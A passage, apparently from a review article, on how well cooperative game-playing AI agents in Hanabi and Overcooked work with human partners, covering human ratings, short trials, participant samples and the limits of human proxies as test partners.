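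Other-Play was meant to play well with unfamiliar partners, but it assumes they trained the same way it did. People who know Hanabi expect a hint to have a specific meaning and get frustrated when their partner ignores it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people said playing with Other-Play took little mental effort because they had given up trying to work with it.

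A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this wasn't peculiar to Other-Play. The researchers tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers ignored the first game with each. When they left out an agent that played at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of its teamwork was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The ratings had no significant correlation with how well an agent played with unrelated AI agents.

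Any-Play, one of the eight agents, was trained in a way that resembles fictitious co-play. It averaged 16.1 points with unrelated AI agents, second to Other-Play's 16.4, but people gave both low ratings. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which relies on what hints actually reveal, scored between 12.5 and 14.8 with unrelated agents and received some of the highest ratings. People can therefore like an agent that learned by itself, but tests with other AI agents may not show which agents people will like.

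Obvious mistakes probably explain part of the dislike. Players could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where people pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent was already enough to show that the card was unplayable. Such a move may lose few points but badly damage a person's trust.

### Short games and familiar baselines

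All the Overcooked trials are short. In the trial of Cross-Environment Co-Play, people played only one 200-step game with each agent, which would take 40 seconds at the speed of Strouse and colleagues' games. Such short trials can show whether an agent copes with someone new, but not whether the two get better together. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over successive games of Overcooked. People paired with an AI tended to take over delivering the dishes, but their scores stayed about the same. An agent that does well in a first game might therefore be a worse long-term partner than a person who starts badly.

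People also learn the game during a trial. About half of Liang and colleagues' participants were new to Overcooked, and scores rose as they played more games. Random ordering keeps this from favouring one agent on average, but the results still describe beginners more than skilled players. Kang and colleagues tested State-Blocked Coordination with 40 people in one-minute games. Scores were generally lower with people than with AI partners, which they attributed to differences in experience. In Hanabi, the experienced players disliked the learned agent more than other players did, so a trial with mostly beginners could miss an important problem.

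Most participants were paid online workers. Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, and more than four-fifths of Liang and colleagues' participants were under 38. Sheng and Paleja ran almost all their 30-person study face to face. But each participant filled in only one questionnaire per agent, covering three kitchens, so the ratings can't show whether people liked an agent in one kitchen and disliked it in another.

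The results depend as much on which agents are compared as on which people take part. E3T scored higher than Cross-Environment Cooperation in 2025, but the 2026 trial of Cross-Environment Co-Play included neither E3T nor GAMMA, so it isn't known whether the newest method would beat either of them. Fictitious co-play was the best agent in 2021 but one of the weakest in later trials, partly because other methods have improved. The later versions also weren't always the same as the original. Strouse and colleagues built its set of partners from 32 training runs, while Liang and colleagues used eight. Overlapping groups at the University of Washington ran the trials of GAMMA, Cross-Environment Cooperation and Cross-Environment Co-Play, so it would be useful for others to repeat them.

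### How far a human proxy can replace people

Human proxies, which imitate people, let researchers run thousands of games without recruiting anyone, but agents can rank differently with proxies than with real people. In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues' final GAMMA agent did no better with a proxy than the agent trained with an imitation of people. With real people, the GAMMA agent scored 91 and the other agent scored 54. An agent trained with one imitation can learn habits that suit another built in the same way, which gives it an advantage when it is tested with a proxy.

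The proxies are also crude. The researchers built those for the Cross-Environment Co-Play tests from only three to five recorded games per kitchen, using a small network with no memory. Such a proxy can't learn from what its partner did earlier in the game, so it lacks the adaptation that makes people hard to play with. Cross-Environment Co-Play still came first both with these proxies and in the human trial, so a proxy can help to narrow down a list of agents, provided that none of them trained with a similar proxy. Designers still have to ask people which of the remaining agents they would choose to play with again.
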